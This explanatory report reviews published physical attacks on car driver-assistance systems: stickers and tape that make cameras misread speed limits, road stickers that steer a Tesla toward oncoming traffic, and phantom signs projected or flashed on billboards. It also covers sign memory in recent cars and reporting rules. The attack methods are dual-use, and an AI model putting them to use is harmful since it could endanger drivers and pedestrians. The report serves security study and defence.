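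Yan told Business Insider that Tesla appreciated the work and was looking into it. Sophos' *Tesla Model S's Autopilot can be blinded with off-the-shelf hardware* (2016) reports that Tesla also said it had not managed to reproduce any real-world case that put its drivers at risk. Both replies can be true, because the radar test involved no driving and the collisions happened at parking speed. Tesla began leaving radar out of new cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, so these results are of little use for judging its later models.

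### Road stickers and projected signs in 2019

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S running software version 2018.6.1. The lab had broken into the car's Autopilot computer, so it could feed in test images and read the neural network's output.

The researchers first tried to hide a lane line from Tesla's lane detection. Patches around the line worked, but even the smallest effective version was so conspicuous that they expected a driver to notice it. They concluded that lane detection was robust against this attack, perhaps because Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

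A network that detects faint, broken lines may also detect a false one, so the researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab then tried adding a lane. They put three small stickers on the ground at a junction, and the self-steering car followed them towards the oncoming lane. They give no success rate for this test. They blame the car's design, because it steered by its camera's lane detection alone and did not check whether the new lane led into oncoming traffic.

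They also started the windscreen wipers in dry weather by showing a pattern on a television in front of the car, and steered the car with a gamepad through the compromised computer. Tesla replied that drivers would not face the television situation in practice. On the stickers, it said that a driver could override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to, a reply that would not apply to a car without a driver. Tesla had already fixed the main weakness behind the gamepad attack, and said it had never seen a customer affected by any of this research.

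In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested a simpler product, the Mobileye 630 PRO. This add-on camera and display warns the driver but does not steer or brake. The researchers fitted one to a Renault Captur and projected pictures of speed-limit signs onto a screen as the car drove past at about 25 km/h.

The unit registered a projected speed-limit sign that lasted only a tenth of a second. It accepted round signs in any colour but ignored seven other shapes. It also read some nonexistent limits as real ones, showing 71 as 70, 88 as 80 and 190 as 110, so it apparently matched unfamiliar signs to the closest familiar one instead of rejecting them. In the final test, a drone carried the projector over a city street with a 30 km/h limit, and the display showed 90.

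Nassi and colleagues describe this as effectively controlling the car remotely, which is an overstatement because the device only shows the driver a number. They had sent their findings to Mobileye and Tesla and were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, also from 2019, reported that specially optimised speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial recognition system in real driving conditions. A plain picture of a sign, with no optimisation, had fooled the Mobileye unit.

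### A strip of tape and a billboard in 2020

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes a similarly simple attack. The researchers began with four stickers, whose positions they had worked out on their own image classifier. The stickers made two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The misreading persisted as the researchers removed stickers, and eventually a two-inch strip of black tape on the 3 was enough to cause it.

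One of the Teslas could also use the sign to set its cruise control. When the driver double-tapped the lever to turn it on, the car started to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. This is a system-level result on an unmodified car, though the driver had to accept the new speed.

Tesla acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix that generation of hardware. A Mobileye spokesperson said that a person might also read the altered sign as 85, and that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. The first point has some force because the tape changed the digit, but a person would also question an 85 mph limit on a 35 mph street, while the car treated it as valid. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera did not misread the sign,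 although McAfee calls its testing of that camera very limited.

In February 2020, McAfee noted that the newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read traffic signs, but by October they evidently did. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) showed a stop sign for 125 milliseconds within an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. At 30 frames a second, 125 milliseconds is about four frames, fewer than the six that the tracker in Jia and colleagues' 2019 study needed to accept a new object.

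A picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road also made the Tesla brake. Radar and ultrasonic sensors would have detected nothing there, so Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes even when only the camera detects something.

The researchers' proposed defence uses only the camera. Four small neural networks check whether an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings look real, and together recognised 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real object. The researchers kept Tesla and Mobileye informed by email. They argue that phantoms are not bugs fixable with a few lines of code, because nobody had trained the detectors to tell a person from a picture of one.

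### Four recent cars and thirty combinations

These tests show that attacks could fool particular cars, but each test covered only one or two products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four cars to find out how common the weakness is. They tested attacks that other researchers had designed to hide signs.

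The four cars tested came from a list of five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Because of an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper does not identify which four were tested or link results to specific models. Car 1 recognised stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised speed-limit signs, and Car 2 recognised both.

The researchers reproduced three published attacks. One is Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack on stop signs, another comes from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and the third, from 2022, had already fooled one unnamed commercial car. None of the original teams had released its code, so the reproductions may differ from the originals. However, two closely matched the published success rates, and the other did better.

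For each attack and each kind of sign, they designed one pattern against YOLO v5 and another against Faster R-CNN, two detectors whose workings are public, hoping that the patterns would also work on the cars' secret software. Five pairings of car and sign, with six patterns each, made 30 combinations.

The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without an attack, every car displayed every sign.

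| Attack | Success on other research models, as first published | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 0 of 2 patterns | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| The 2022 attack | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the highest published rate never worked, while the one with the lowest did. Success on research models was therefore a poor predictor of success on these cars.

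Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times, and each either succeeded every time or failed every time. This consistency suggests that the outcome depended on the match between pattern and car rather than on luck. Three runs are still few, since a pattern that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight.

For the same reason, the 6.7% average over patterns does not measure an attacker's chance of success. An attacker could practise on a car of the same model and discard most of the patterns. To hide a stop sign from Car 2, they would pick one of the two patterns that always worked, but no pattern worked on Car 1.

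The researchers estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all sales of all five brands, although they did not test one of the brands, and is based on the assumption that one model represents everything its maker sells. Excluding the untested brand would lower the share to about 19% if that brand were Toyota.

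The tests also checked only what the cars displayed, so they did not show whether any car would have driven through a junction. They covered only attacks that hide signs. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, announced that attacks could hide signs from some autonomous vehicles and make false ones appear to others, but the evidence on false signs comes from research models.

### What a car remembers about a sign

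While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars keep detected signs in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. They then drove past where it had been 20, 40 or 60 seconds later.

Car 1 dropped the sign every time. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still treated it as present in every run, even after a minute. A typical object tracker drops an unseen object within three seconds, but these cars seem to store the sign with its location and delete it only after passing that spot.

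Memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to add. Suppose a car can detect a sign over a distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to memorise what it detects. The approach then contains this many chances to memorise the sign:

*m* = *d* / (*vt*)

To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed at every one of them. To add a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If *f* is the chance of success each time, and the chances are independent, then:

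chance of hiding a sign = *f*ᵐ

chance of adding a sign = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

With *f* = 0.5 and five chances, an attacker hides a sign 3% of the time and adds one 97% of the time. A study that reported only the average success rate per frame would give 50% for both. When *f* varies with distance, as it does in practice, the formula multiplies the values for each distance, so a low value on one stretch of road can make a hiding attack fail.

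The researchers printed the patterns from the published attacks and tested them outdoors on the research models they were designed for. They averaged the results over speeds from 25 to 35 mph and memorising times of up to a second.

| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
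| The 2022 attack | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The difference comes from the distance at which the car memorises a sign. Eykholt and colleagues' pattern hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would memorise it.

However, a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if it first detects a stop sign 10 metres away. The estimate counts this as a failed attack because the sign appears on the display before the car passes it. Beyond 15 metres, the pattern's success rate never fell below 65%, so against automatic braking it would probably succeed more often than the estimated 6.6%. The estimate is fairer for speed-limit signs, where late detection is good enough because the limit applies only after the car has passed the sign.

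Adding signs gave the opposite result. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, the hiding attack looked stronger than the adding attack when measured per frame. With memory, the estimated success was 87.6% for adding and 45.1% for hiding when the attacker knew the model, and 64.2% for adding and 12.4% for hiding when the pattern had to work on unfamiliar models. Memory also reduces the benefit of elaborate patterns. Combining a long-range and a short-range pattern in one false sign raised average success per frame by 22 percentage points, but it raised success with memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

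It would also explain why a flash on a billboard can be enough, but nobody has shown that the Tesla in the 2020 test remembered signs this way.

Memory does not fully explain why the patterns failed, though. Car 1 resisted all six patterns without any memory, and the only car that any pattern fooled, Car 2, did remember signs. The cars' detectors must differ in other ways too. Wang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, such as manufacturers tuning detectors to avoid false alarms, but they could not inspect the software to check.

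The low speed of the tests probably also made the attacks less likely to succeed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If the car needs a second to memorise a sign and an attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, the formula gives the attacker a 10% chance of success at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. A pattern that failed on the roof might work on a real street.

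### Production cars since then

A short search on 6 December 2026 found no 2026 test of an attack on a production car. Researchers have mostly used cheaper targets. Sun and colleagues did their physical hijacking test with a small hobby car, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) used research platforms. *AD²* (2026) tested attacks on end-to-end driving models in simulation because covering the same range of situations with a real vehicle would be expensive and demanding.

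Researchers can still test production cars independently. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes a safety test of Tesla's Full Self-Driving at Mcity, a closed test site. The researchers had no access to the car's data. They moved a dummy car and a dummy child on low platforms that the Tesla could safely drive over, and tracked everything with precise satellite positioning.

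The Tesla drove at 20 mph and passed all ten cases. Nobody was trying to deceive it, so the result is not evidence about how it would handle attacks. It is also limited evidence of safety, because if the ten cases were a random sample, ten passes would still be compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. But the same track, platforms and measurements would suit an attack test that measures how the car drives instead of what it displays.

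### Incidents on public roads

On public roads, it is often unclear whether anyone meant to interfere with a car and whether its sensors received false input. The best-documented incidents differ on both points.

| Incident | Was it deliberate? | Was a sensor deceived? |
|---|---|---|
| Car thefts by CAN injection | Yes, for theft | No, the false messages entered through the wiring |
| Traffic cones on robotaxis, 2023 | Yes, as a protest | No, the cones were real |
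| False satellite positions around Israel, 2023–2024 | Yes, but cars were not the target | Yes, satellite receivers |
| Sudden braking that led to a Tesla recall, 2021 | No, a software fault | No |
| Sudden braking that led to a US investigation, 2022 | Not established | Not established |

In 2022, thieves in London stole a Toyota RAV4 that belonged to Ian Tabor, a car-security researcher. Tabor and the engineer Ken Tindell worked out how they did it, and Tindell published an explanation in 2023. The thieves had reached the car's wiring from outside and connected a device that imitated the unit responsible for recognising the key. Criminals were selling such devices ready-made. Of these incidents, this is the clearest case of criminals using a technique that researchers had described. They used it to unlock and start parked cars, which is obviously profitable, and the attack did not involve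 driver assistance.

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis, which then stopped and waited for help. This resembles the weakness that PlanFuzz looked for, in which an ordinary object keeps an overcautious planner from proceeding. The activists needed no knowledge of the software. The cars may not have made a mistake, since a vehicle with something on its bonnet probably should stop.

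During the war in Gaza, navigation apps showed drivers in Israel as being at Beirut airport. The Israeli military said in April 2024 that it was disrupting satellite navigation to counter threats such as missiles and drones. This spoofing affected ordinary drivers on public roads, but a person who can see the street is unlikely to believe such a large error.

Unexplained braking is the hardest category to judge, because a phantom attack would look the same. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update made some of them brake for no reason, and traced the problem to a communication fault between two chips. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints of sudden braking in nine months. The agency knew of no crashes or injuries at the time and treated the matter as a possible defect. Hundreds of complaints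 from different places are far more likely to come from a defect than from hundreds of attackers, though a handful of attacks among them would be very hard to identify.

### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system or a level 2 system was on within the 30 seconds before impact. The version that took effect in June 2025 requires reports on level 2 cars only for more serious crashes, such as those with a death or an airbag deployment. Companies do not have to report a car that brakes for a phantom if no crash follows. They can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash as confidential, and Tesla has done so.

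A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to tell NHTSA within five working days. A security weakness can count as a safety defect, as it did in the 2015 Jeep recall. NHTSA's more detailed guidance on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024, requires manufacturers to monitor attacks on their vehicles and report to the approval authority at least once a year. It does not require anyone to publish those reports.

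A company can report an attack only if someone recognises it. A projected image leaves nothing at the scene, and the car may not have recorded the moment it appeared. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers behind the phantom tests, says in Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* that "Somebody's car will just react, and they won't understand why". A printed patch is easier to find, but an investigator has to think of looking for one.

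In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this kind in the wild. That statement and Tesla's from 2019 are too old to describe the present, and even when they were made they were only weak evidence that no attacks had happened.

Suppose there are ten attacks a year, one in twenty causes a crash serious enough to report, and investigators recognise one in ten of those. The expected number of recognised attacks is 0.05 a year, so a year with none is about 95% likely. With a thousand attacks a year at the same rates, the expected number is five, and a year with none is less than 1% likely. On these invented but not unreasonable figures, a year with no recognised attacks would be strong evidence against frequent attacks but very weak evidence against rare ones.
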